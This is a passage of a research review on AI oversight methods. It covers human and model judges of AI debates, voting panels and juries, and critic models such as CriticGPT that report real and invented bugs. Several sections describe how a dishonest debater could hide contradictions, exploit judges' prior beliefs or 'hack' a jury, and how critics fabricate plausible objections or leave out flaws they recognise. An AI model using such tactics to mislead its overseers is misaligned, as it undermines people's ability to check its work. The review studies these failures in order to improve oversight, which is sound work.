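Of the 369 participants, 242 wrote usable explanations of their verdicts. Two researchers sorted these by the main kind of reasoning into eight categories, which they developed as they read. One category was for judges who relied on a contradiction or inconsistency in the story or in someone's testimony. Of the eight judges of manipulated debates in this category, two (25%) chose the manipulated side, compared with 119 (63%) of the other 188 judges of manipulated debates. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that attention to a debate's logical structure can help judges.

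Eight people are far too few to show this. The 95% confidence interval for two in eight runs from 3% to 65%, so it includes the rate for everyone else. An exact test of the difference gives a *p*-value of about 0.06. Even that overstates the evidence, because with eight categories, one is fairly likely to stand out by chance.

The comparison has a more basic flaw. Nine judges relied on an inconsistency, one of them in a plain debate, and all nine picked the culprit. A judge who picks the culprit sides with the manipulated debater only when the honest debater used the device. Two in eight therefore means that two of these judges happened to read a debate in which the honest debater used a device, and six read one in which the dishonest debater did. If both were equally likely, two or fewer out of eight would come up about 14% of the time.

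It is also unsurprising that all nine were right, because they had all read about the missing quarterback, the easiest of the four stories, where 72% of the judges who gave explanations picked the culprit. The solution to that story depends on a contradiction. The quarterback's mother says he left his packed lunch on the kitchen counter, but the detectives have seen it in his locker. Judges who noticed this had found a conflict between a character's statement and the evidence, which is useful but different from noticing that a debater has contradicted himself or argued badly.

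In manipulated debates, 9 of the 19 judges (47%) who mentioned a flaw in a debater's reasoning chose the manipulated side, compared with 104 of the 162 (64%) who mentioned neither a flaw nor a bias. This difference, too, is small enough to be due to chance.

The necklace story shows how a judge can overlook a weakness in an accusation. Of the 13 judges who reasoned mainly from opportunity, only two picked the culprit. Many of the others thought the colonel, who was innocent, could have hidden the necklace in his large coat pockets. But the hostess had hung up his coat when he arrived. This doesn't strictly rule him out, because the coat was in a closet near the bedroom. The hostess concedes in the solution that he might have slipped the necklace into it there, and she rules him out partly because he is too clumsy to have done it quietly. An honest debater who called the theory contradictory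 would therefore be overstating a good objection.

### Readers who overlook contradictions in a text

Psychologists have planted contradictions in short texts to measure more directly how often people notice them. Many of their readers knew to look for contradictions, unlike the judges in the detective debates.

In *The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982), 94 students searched texts for contradictions between two neighbouring sentences. They missed 35% of the contradictions, even though they could reread the text as often as they liked and had seen two examples. The miss rate depended on the length of the text and on how the second sentence was phrased. For example, one passage says that voters' opinions change erratically. In one version, the next sentence refers to "this stability" as if the text had already mentioned it. In the other, it says that confusion keeps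 people out of politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions".

| Length of text | Missed when phrased as already known | Missed when phrased as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 11% | 32% |
| Three paragraphs | 36% | 62% |

Glenberg and colleagues explain that when a phrase refers back to something, readers look for a match in the earlier text and notice a conflict if they find the opposite. But they add new information to what they have read without checking it. A dishonest debater could therefore hide a contradiction by presenting the second statement as a new point. An honest debater can expose the contradiction by referring back to the first statement, which makes the judge compare the two.

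Students who missed a contradiction often felt they had understood the text. In the hardest condition, 24 of the 29 who missed it rated their understanding at 3 or 4 out of 4. Similarly, the most confident judges in the detective debates identified the culprit less than half the time. A judge's confidence is thus a poor guide to whether the judge has missed something.

Baker and Anderson (1981), in *Effects of Inconsistent Information on Text Processing*, had 90 students read history passages on a computer, one sentence at a time. One passage said that all industries were privately owned, and then that the government owned the textile industry. Students spent more time on sentences that conflicted with others, which suggests that many noticed a problem while reading. When asked afterwards, they identified about two thirds of the inconsistencies. Students warned in advance did no better, so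 telling judges to watch for contradictions may not help much.

Slower reading may help more. *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information* found that people told to read slowly were more likely to notice when a text conflicted with their memory, and they resisted misleading information better. Liu and colleagues made participants keep each speech open for a minimum time, but they based that time on a reading speed of 600 words per minute, much faster than most people read.

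#### Why readers miss them

A reader can miss a contradiction by forgetting one of the statements or by remembering both without comparing them. *What Causes Children's Failures to Detect Inconsistencies in Text?* tried to separate these two explanations. Forgetting can't explain every miss, because in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with seemingly obvious inconsistencies, although they remembered the information well when asked and could draw the necessary inferences.

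Adults also explain contradictions away. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, had people read short paragraphs containing two contradictory statements and later recall them. Many did not notice the contradiction. These readers often recalled only one of the statements, or neither, or added an explanation that removed the conflict. Otero and Kintsch argue that such readers hold too strongly to their overall interpretation of the text or to their prior beliefs.

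They simulated this with a model of reading in which each word first calls up all its associations, including ones that do not fit. Associations that support each other then grow stronger and the rest fade, which usually leaves the correct meaning. But if a reader gives one idea too much weight, it can suppress a statement that conflicts with it. Otero (1995), in *Estrategias básicas de aprendizaje frente a contenidos y métodos en la enseñanza*, describes a Spanish student who read that superconductivity is the disappearance of electrical resistance and later recalled that it occurs on surfaces without friction. She had apparently connected "resistance" with friction, and this suppressed the electrical meaning. Otero admits that the model explains such mistakes only after the fact and can't predict who will make them.

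Something similar may have happened to the judge in the debate about *The Avenger*, who kept believing the narrator was purely logical despite a quotation in which the narrator cries. If so, besides showing the judge both statements, the honest debater may have to explain why no interpretation can reconcile them.

Readers who look hard for contradictions also find ones that are not there. In the experiment by Glenberg and colleagues, students reported a contradiction in 17% of the consistent one-paragraph texts and 30% of the longer ones. Baker and Anderson ran a second study in which 36 other students had to explain each inconsistency they found. These students detected the planted ones about as often as before, but in 71% of their answers about consistent passages, they reported an inconsistency that the researchers had not planted. Many of these reports were about conflicts with the students'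 own beliefs about history, such as the belief that Moslem society had no serfs or poor peasants. A dishonest debater could exploit this habit by alleging a contradiction that fits the judge's beliefs.

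## Judges with prior beliefs and panels of judges

Judges of the story debates usually began undecided, because they knew nothing about the plot. On real questions, judges often already have an opinion and may notice only the objections that suit it. Two studies therefore recorded what judges believed before a debate, to find out whether debating corrects judges who start out wrong. One of the studies also compared single judges with groups.

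### Mainstream and sceptical judges of COVID-19 claims

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims were true or false. One claim was that homemade cloth masks protect less well than surgical ones. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session.

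| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Judges were about ten points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. The advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the second figure is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.2). Debate made both groups about seven points more accurate. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The sceptics were only slightly worse at judging individual claims to begin with, so a judge's general outlook is a poor guide to whether the judge needed correcting.

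The reported percentages imply that judges corrected their wrong first answers about as often after a debate (74 of 165, or 45%) as after consultancy (79 of 173, or 46%). They abandoned 15% of their correct first answers after a debate, compared with 31% after consultancy. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges who had started with the right one switched to it about half the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy thus came from judges keeping correct answers more often.

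Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o-style debates with model judges, which assessed claims about both COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, model judges with invented personal profiles and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 69.8% for model judges without them.

### Unfamiliar science and technology

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study of 507 human judgments about subjects that, unlike COVID-19, most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. For each of ten topics, they wrote a true and a false general belief, and then ten pairs of more specific statements. One false general belief is that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. A person who believes this will probably also believe that in the 1970s the United States only funded exploratory research into supersonic passenger flights. The correct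 statement in this pair is that it banned such flights.

About half the judges started with the true general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read a three-round debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (*p* = 0.028). In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, although the judges became more confident.

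The gain of 16 points probably overstates the effect. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, 38 of whom were right before the debate and 53 after it. A group that starts below 50% on a question with two options has partly been unlucky, and this group's final score was not significantly better than guessing. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Across all three groups, 324 people in total, accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. This smaller gain is a more reliable estimate, and 59% is clearly better than chance.

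For another group, Carro and colleagues changed the question after the debate. A judge who had read about the ban on supersonic flights might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. In this group, 58.4% of judges were right, almost the same share as among those who answered the original question. This suggests that people revised their general belief rather than just remembering who had won, but 58.4% is not significantly better than chance.

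Confidence helped predict accuracy here, unlike in the detective debates with planted fallacies. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% were right, compared with 75% of those who were at least 85% confident. Only 27.6% were that confident, so a developer who used only the confident verdicts would discard most of the data.

These experiments measure judges' verdicts, so their accuracy figures cannot give a hit rate or a false-alarm rate for detecting contradictions. A judge who reaches the wrong answer may have overlooked a conflict in the dishonest debater's case or believed in one that the dishonest debater made up, and the accuracy figures are the same either way. A judge may also reach the right answer for a bad reason.

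### Model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to weaker language models. These are the results for judges that had no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
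| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 became less accurate after both debate and consultancy, but only the drop after consultancy (84.4% to 76.6%) was significant. Gemma, a small model, went from fairly good answers to guessing.

Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate and many chances to be misled. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the judge is neither too close to the debaters in ability nor too far behind. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close and Gemma too weak. But GPT-5.2 is stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so closeness in ability can't be the whole explanation.

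The researchers made model judges start out wrong by writing a false general belief into their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%. The instructions told the judges to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the wrong answer may simply have been following the assigned point of view, so this is weak evidence about how models revise beliefs of their own.

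### Believing that the AI is usually right

A judge can also have a prior belief about the system under evaluation. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants knew that GPT-4's answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They saw its answer to each question and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

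GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, so they would have done as well by always agreeing with GPT-4. After their research, they were more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones, although the increase was smaller for those. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted GPT-4 and had taken this as a sign that it was right.

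It is reasonable for a layperson who finds no contradiction to become slightly more confident in GPT-4's answer. Suppose that a layperson's research exposes one wrong answer in five and never casts doubt on a correct one. Finding no contradiction should then raise confidence from 75% to 79%. A larger increase would overestimate how often the research exposes wrong answers. The lists of suggested questions did not help much, since experts thought that only 39% of the questions would lead a layperson towards GPT-4's mistake.

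Recchia and colleagues did not test multi-round debates. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, participants who saw one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. The model's own accuracy is a harder baseline to beat than the one in ordinary consultancy, where a judge who always defers to the consultant scores only 50%. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had beaten a leading model that gave its own best answer.

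### When a vote cancels errors

If single judges are unreliable, several might do better. According to a classic result called the Condorcet jury theorem, which Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, apply to panels of experts, adding judges makes a majority vote more accurate if each is right more often than not and they err independently. For three judges who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

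*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*).

The first term is the probability that all three judges are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. With *p* = 0.6, the sum is 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648, so a vote of three judges is about five percentage points more accurate than one judge. With *p* = 0.4, the sum is 0.352, so a vote among judges who are usually wrong is less accurate than a single judge's verdict.

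Errors are often not independent, as when the colonel's coat pockets misled several judges of the necklace story. Suppose that one debate in three contains a trick that leaves each judge with only a 20% chance of being right, while in the other two each judge has an 80% chance. A single judge is still right 60% of the time on average, but adding judges now helps much less:

| Number of judges | Independent errors | A trick in one debate out of three |
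|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 63% |
| 7 | 71% | 66% |
| 101 | 98% | 67% |

The vote cancels the scattered errors in the ordinary debates but makes a wrong verdict even more likely in the debates with the trick. With three judges, the two situations are almost impossible to tell apart from accuracy alone.

Agreement among the judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. *When Consensus Acquits* criticises the standard theory of collective verdicts for assuming that judges' impressions are independent given the truth. That assumption fails if someone can sway the whole panel. In the example, a unanimous panel of three is right 77% of the time if errors are independent, but 66% of the time if some debates contain the trick.

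### Groups of people

To test voting among human judges, Carro and colleagues grouped verdicts they had already collected. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With equal votes, it rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Both gains are significant (*p* = 0.028), and 65.3% was the highest accuracy human judges reached in the study.

Most of this gain came from the debates rather than the voting. Individual judges in the same data were right about 47% of the time before the debate and 61% after it. If the judges in each group of three had voted independently, the formula would predict a rise from 46% to 66%, because majority voting amplifies a rise in individual accuracy from below 50% to above it. Compared with individual judges after the debate, equal voting added about one point and weighted voting about four. The percentages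 are consistent with a sample of only 72 groups, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points, so the study does not establish that voting beats a single judge.

Discussing the debate did not help either. When two to four people discussed it for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another condition, one person discussed it with two language models, each of which defended one of the statements. The person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which is not significant.

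### Panels of models

For the model panels, Carro and colleagues assigned each judge a true or a false general belief. Every debate went to one panel where judges with the true belief had a majority of one and to another where judges with the false belief had it. Panels had three or seven members. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels mixed five models assigned different demographic profiles.

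No method significantly improved the panels' accuracy from start to finish. In uniform panels of three, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with equal voting and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted voting. When the judges had to reach a consensus, their discussion lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three.

The voting results follow largely from the design. Nearly all judges voted in line with their assigned belief, and in half the panels most judges were assigned the false one, so the majority had to be wrong about half the time. The experiment shows that a majority vote does not correct an error most of the panel shares, but it does not measure how often model judges share errors they were not assigned.

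The discussions are more informative, because judges could change their minds. After the debate, some judges disagreed with most of their panel. The table shows how often they then switched to the majority's answer when no consensus was required:

| Panel | Judges with the true belief | Judges with the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, three judges | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Uniform, seven judges | 16.5% | 8.6% |
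| Diverse, three judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Diverse, seven judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, even though the correct minorities were more confident. In diverse panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often. Discussion accordingly raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), but these panels had scored 61.3% before the debate, so their overall gain was only 3 percentage points.

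Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive among identical judges, which would challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They also offer a simpler explanation, that judges with a false belief held on to their assigned role more firmly. The evidence for the asymmetry is uneven, since the contrast between uniform and diverse panels is significant for seven judges but not for three (*p* = 0.21). The diverse panels also varied in models and demographic profiles, so it is unclear which mattered.

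### Juries as a defence against judge hacking

In *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this danger. As Carro and colleagues describe the argument, a jury helps only if its members do not share biases. The argument leaves open how to use the judges' confidence, how diverse the jury should be, whether its members should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

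The example of the trick shows why diversity helps. If all three judges fall for it 80% of the time, the majority is right in only 10% of the debates that contain it. If only one judge falls for it that often and the other two are right 80% of the time, the majority is right in 70% of them.

The panel results fit this argument but only partly test it. Uniform panels kept their majority's error, as Voudouris and colleagues predict, and discussion helped only diverse panels. Among human judges, weighting votes by confidence gave the best results, but the margin was too small to rely on. Carro and colleagues never combined diversity with independent voting, the arrangement the theorem favours.

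They also measured performance on assigned statements, with debaters who had no chance to learn what the panel gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues consider it crucial how a jury performs against the most damaging claims a debater could make, and training pushes debaters towards those claims. A larger jury would reward a trick that fools each judge 80% of the time more reliably than a single judge does, because the trick would win a majority 90% of the time with three identical judges and 97% of the time with seven.

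## Critics that report false errors in summaries and code

In critique, unlike in debate, no opponent answers a fabricated objection, so the judge has to spot it alone. OpenAI tested critics on summaries in 2022 and on code in 2024. In both studies, people found more real faults with a critic's help but also accepted some false reports.

### Summaries with planted flaws

Saunders and colleagues paid people to find faults in summaries of stories, Wikipedia articles and news reports. For each summary, one reader worked alone and another saw up to eight critiques by a language model. Each critique was shown with the model's estimate of the chance that it was helpful. The second reader could adopt a critique with one click, edit it or ignore it.

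Readers helped by critiques reported about 50% more faults than readers without help. When the model had written the summary, they found fault with 78% of summaries instead of 54%, and their average rating was 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. But readers who believed invalid critiques would have produced the same pattern. Saunders and colleagues therefore had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw. The writers later judged whether readers had found the planted flaws and whether the readers' critiques were valid.

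| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Readers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Invalid critiques per summary (implied) | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Readers with help submitted critiques that were about as likely to be valid as those from readers without help, but they submitted more of them, so the number of invalid critiques rose by about 70%. They submitted only about 1.35 critiques per summary, so they did not adopt every critique they saw. Nobody reported how many of the critiques they rejected were invalid, so a false-alarm rate can't be calculated from the experiment.

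In one misleading summary about Azerbaijan's interior ministry, the writer had replaced "the police service" with "the judges", so the ministry seemed to prevent crimes by judges. The reader without help complained only about missing duties, but the reader with help adopted a critique that identified the change.

In another case, a fabricated objection misled a reader. A summary of the Isle of Man Treasury's responsibilities included the work of its customs division. The critic objected that the Treasury is responsible for the division's functions but is not the division, and the reader concluded that the information should be removed. But if the Treasury is responsible for the division's functions, they belong in the summary. The reader could see that the model had given this critique a 4% chance of being helpful, yet accepted it and missed the planted flaw, which was that the summary left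 out most of the Treasury's duties without saying so.

The model had to criticise every answer. It wrote that one answer, a list of three ways to accompany Bach's motets, "could be clearer in its pronoun use", although the answer contains no pronouns. The model gave this critique a 3% chance of being helpful, so a filter based on its own estimates would have removed it. Such a filter also makes mistakes. The model gave an 83% chance of being helpful to a complaint about a missing detail in a summary of a woman's family, but a human reader marked the complaint as unhelpful.

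### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A model may be able to detect that a summary is bad without being able to explain why. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had their model write two summaries of the same text. To test recognition, they kept the summary that the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To test whether the model could describe flaws, they chose again from the same pair, this time using critiques. The model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was. The researchers kept the summary with the less serious flaw, counting an invalid critique as no flaw.

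Recognition picked better summaries than the critiques did, so the model had some information about quality that it left out of its critiques. The gap was about the same in larger and smaller models. It also appeared in logic puzzles, but the critiques did better in addition problems and multiple-choice reading tests. One possible reason is that a program checks every critique in these tasks, so the model can try an objection it is unsure of and the program will discard it if it is wrong.

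The gap doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model might recognise the writing style of someone whose summaries are often poor, without detecting any particular flaw.

To close the gap, a critic would have to explain real flaws and be unable to make a convincing case against sound work. A further test suggests that the second requirement is hard to meet. The model had to tell honest summaries from misleading ones. It did better when it estimated whether each summary had a flaw than when it wrote critiques of both and compared its estimates of how helpful the best critiques were. Writing more critiques helped, but never enough to match the first method. If the model can find a plausible complaint about almost any summary, such a complaint is weak evidence that a summary is misleading. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the model's helpfulness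 estimates favoured minor complaints over serious ones.

### Inserted and natural bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code written by ChatGPT. Their critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained on human ratings of critiques. To get code with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Another test used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and an earlier reviewer had caught. These were less serious and easier to find than the inserted ones.

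Contractors then compared critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They had a description of the known bug, so they could easily tell whether a critique mentioned it. They had no reference for invented bugs and had to work out whether an alleged problem was real. They agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about its other qualities, so the study measures detection of known bugs more reliably than false reports.

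For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those written by unaided people in 63% of comparisons. For inserted bugs, they preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. They found fewer bugs, mainly because they made fewer comments and sometimes did not know the software libraries involved.

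CriticGPT invented bugs less often than ChatGPT did when asked for critiques, but much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues call its rate "still quite high".

One sample shows how hard it can be to spot an invented error. CriticGPT reviewed code that a person had written to encrypt and decrypt messages. It correctly warned that the code discards an authentication tag, which would reveal tampering. It also warned that the code uses the name "Crypto" for a library whose preferred name is "Cryptodome", and could therefore clash with an outdated, insecure library. McAleese and colleagues write that at least one of the critic's comments on this code is invented, but don't say which. The warning about the name is more likely to be invented, because the library does install itself as "Crypto", and a separate edition uses "Cryptodome". But a clash is possible if someone has installed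 both this library and the outdated one, so part of the warning is true. A contractor would need to know the library well to tell the true part from the false part.

#### People working with the critic

In another condition, contractors started from CriticGPT's comments and could edit or delete them and add their own. They often deleted comments but added them less often. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people working alone. The contractors evidently removed some false reports and left others in, even though they could run the code and look things up.

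Other contractors preferred these joint critiques to an unaided person's in 60% of comparisons, and they preferred CriticGPT's own critiques about as often. Removing invented errors therefore did not visibly raise the preference rate, perhaps because the raters missed many of them.

### Finding more bugs and inventing more

A critique with more comments is more likely to mention a given bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. Suppose that each comment has a 15% chance of describing an invented bug, independently of the others. A critique with two comments then has a 28% chance of including at least one invented bug, and a critique with five comments has a 56% chance.

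McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure that lets developers choose how thorough a critique should be. It forces the critic to quote a piece of the code and comment on it, and generates four versions. A reward model, which predicts how contractors would rate a critique, selects the best two. The critic then has to quote and comment again. After four rounds there are 28 critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

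*r* + λ*n*,

where *r* is the reward model's score, *n* is the number of quoted passages and λ is a number that the developer sets.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4, because the reward model rates some of them as probably wrong. With λ = 0.1, the short critique has the higher total, 1.2 against 0.9. Raising λ to 0.3 puts the long one ahead, with 1.9 against 1.6. The settings in the study produced between two and five comments on average.

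People working with CriticGPT made fewer false reports than CriticGPT alone did at the same level of thoroughness. McAleese and colleagues did not know which CriticGPT setting would be best for training, because it was too expensive to collect human ratings and train a separate model for each one.

### When most of the work is correct

The best setting depends partly on how much of the work is faulty. Suppose that a critic checks 1,000 answers, of which 10% are faulty, and flags 80% of the faulty answers and 10% of the correct ones. It flags 80 of the 100 faulty answers and 90 of the 900 correct ones. Of its 170 flags, 90 are false. The same critic does much better when half the answers are faulty and much worse when only 2% are:

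| Faulty answers | Faulty ones flagged | Correct ones flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 11% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 53% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 86% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and a critic flags 80 of them along with 90 correct answers. A judge who rejects every flagged answer judges 890 answers correctly, fewer than the 900 the judge would get right by ignoring the critic and approving everything. The critic helps only if the judge can tell its real reports from its false ones. A judge who accepts 90% of the real reports and 30% of the false ones rejects 72 faulty answers and 27 correct ones, and so judges 945 answers correctly.

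A more cautious setting can also help when few answers are faulty. Suppose it lowers the share of faulty answers a critic flags from 80% to 70%, and the share of correct answers it flags from 10% to 5%. If 100 of 1,000 answers are faulty, a judge who accepts every flag is then right about 925 answers instead of 890. If 500 are faulty, the cautious setting lowers the figure from 850 to 825. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained an inserted bug, so its training may have led it to flag too many errors when most of the code is sound.

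A false-flag rate of 10% is plausible, since *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found that six model reviewers wrongly rejected 10.6% of correct programs. False reports can also overwhelm the people who check them. According to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), the software project curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

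OpenAI chose a cautious setting for a later code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. It can search a whole codebase and run code. They want it to make a comment only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

*P* × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − *P*) × (cost of a false alarm) > 0,

where *P* is the probability that the comment is correct. As an illustration, suppose that a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making if *P* is above 37.5%. The critic in the table meets this standard when 100 answers are faulty (*P* = 47%) but not when 20 are (*P* = 14%).

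For checks used during training, Trębacz and colleagues make the opposite choice and accept more false alarms from an automatic checker if it catches more mistakes. These false alarms can lower the reward for correct work, though they don't waste a programmer's time. The researchers warn that a model trained too hard against such a checker may become overly cautious.

### How often people accept a false critique

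Researchers have often measured how people respond to wrong advice from AI, but few seem to have given people deliberately false critiques of correct work and counted how many they accept. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), a summary of the work on CriticGPT, acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabel answers after seeing an invented problem, but does not give a rate.

Two smaller experiments by McAleese and colleagues partly address this question. In one, CriticGPT criticised answers that a first reviewer had rated flawless, mostly on tasks other than coding. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave such answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Nobody had established which answers were really flawed, so the increase may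 include invented problems that readers believed.

The other experiment used tests as an objective standard. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that had passed the tests and one that had failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. Any fatal bug the critic reported in the passing solution was presumably invented. The critiques did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. The contractors may have believed false reports about as often as real ones, or the critic may have found too few real bugs to help. McAleese and colleagues used an early version of the critic and suspect that it had too little computing power for problems this hard.

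#### Wrong verdicts in fact-checking

In fact-checking, a model that calls a true claim false errs much like a critic that fabricates an objection. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) draws on an experiment by DeVerna and colleagues (2024), in which Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT called 20% of the true headlines false. DeVerna and colleagues found that people who saw these mistaken verdicts believed those true headlines less.

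*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied people who rated whether statements were factually correct. When an assistant gave a wrong verdict with evidence and reasoning, raters did worse than people without help. Also showing the assistant's confidence did not prevent this. A debate did no harm when the model was wrong, but it didn't help when the model was right, so the raters may have ignored it. A wrong verdict in this study could be either a false objection or approval of a false statement, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of false objections.

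People can do better on other tasks. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court rulings against legal requirements. They followed some wrong advice but caught most of the AI's mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from following its mistakes.

#### Reviews that draw attention away

A false error report can draw reviewers' attention away from a real fault even if they don't believe the report. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), professional developers reviewed code either from scratch or starting from comments by ChatGPT, which they were free to discard. According to *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), the 29 developers in that experiment focused on the places ChatGPT had pointed to and overlooked problems elsewhere.

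Reviewers who see many false reports may also stop reading reports altogether. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) said that "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues". Ignoring reports lowers the hit rate as well as the false-alarm rate. In public software projects, *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid comments by people led to a change in the code, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid comments by AI tools. Trębacz and colleagues report that 52.7% of all comments by OpenAI's cautious reviewer led to a change. But a change does not prove that a comment was right, because programmers may also act on a false one.

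Respondents to a survey in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reported factual errors in AI reviews of scientific papers and worried that these errors could mislead human reviewers. The survey did not measure whether the errors actually misled reviewers.

Practice alone may not make people more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 144 students repeatedly took advice from AI assistants, including some unhelpful ones. Without feedback, the students did not learn to rely less on the unhelpful assistants, although their ratings showed some awareness of the difference. People who accept an invented bug may likewise not become more careful if nobody tells them that the code was correct.

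## Model judges that repeat a critic's claim without checking it

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use a weaker language model instead. Such a judge can test an objection by working through the problem, or it can restate what it has read as its verdict. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for this difference in the written reasoning of five model judges. Debate helped three of them but made no difference to the other two, which did much less checking of their own when a critic was present.

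### A critic that is free to agree

In this format, a model called the proposer solves a problem. The critic, a copy of the same model, reads the solution and says whether it agrees. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and neither may change sides. A weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the problem and the solution, so it has the same information as the proposer and the critic. The critic is told that it loses if it rejects a solution that the judge finds correct.

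In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The comparison is fairer than in most earlier experiments because the proposer argues for its own answer instead of an assigned one.

The tasks were 976 programming competition problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In each puzzle, the solver must work out from a few pairs of coloured grids the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid with every cell correct.

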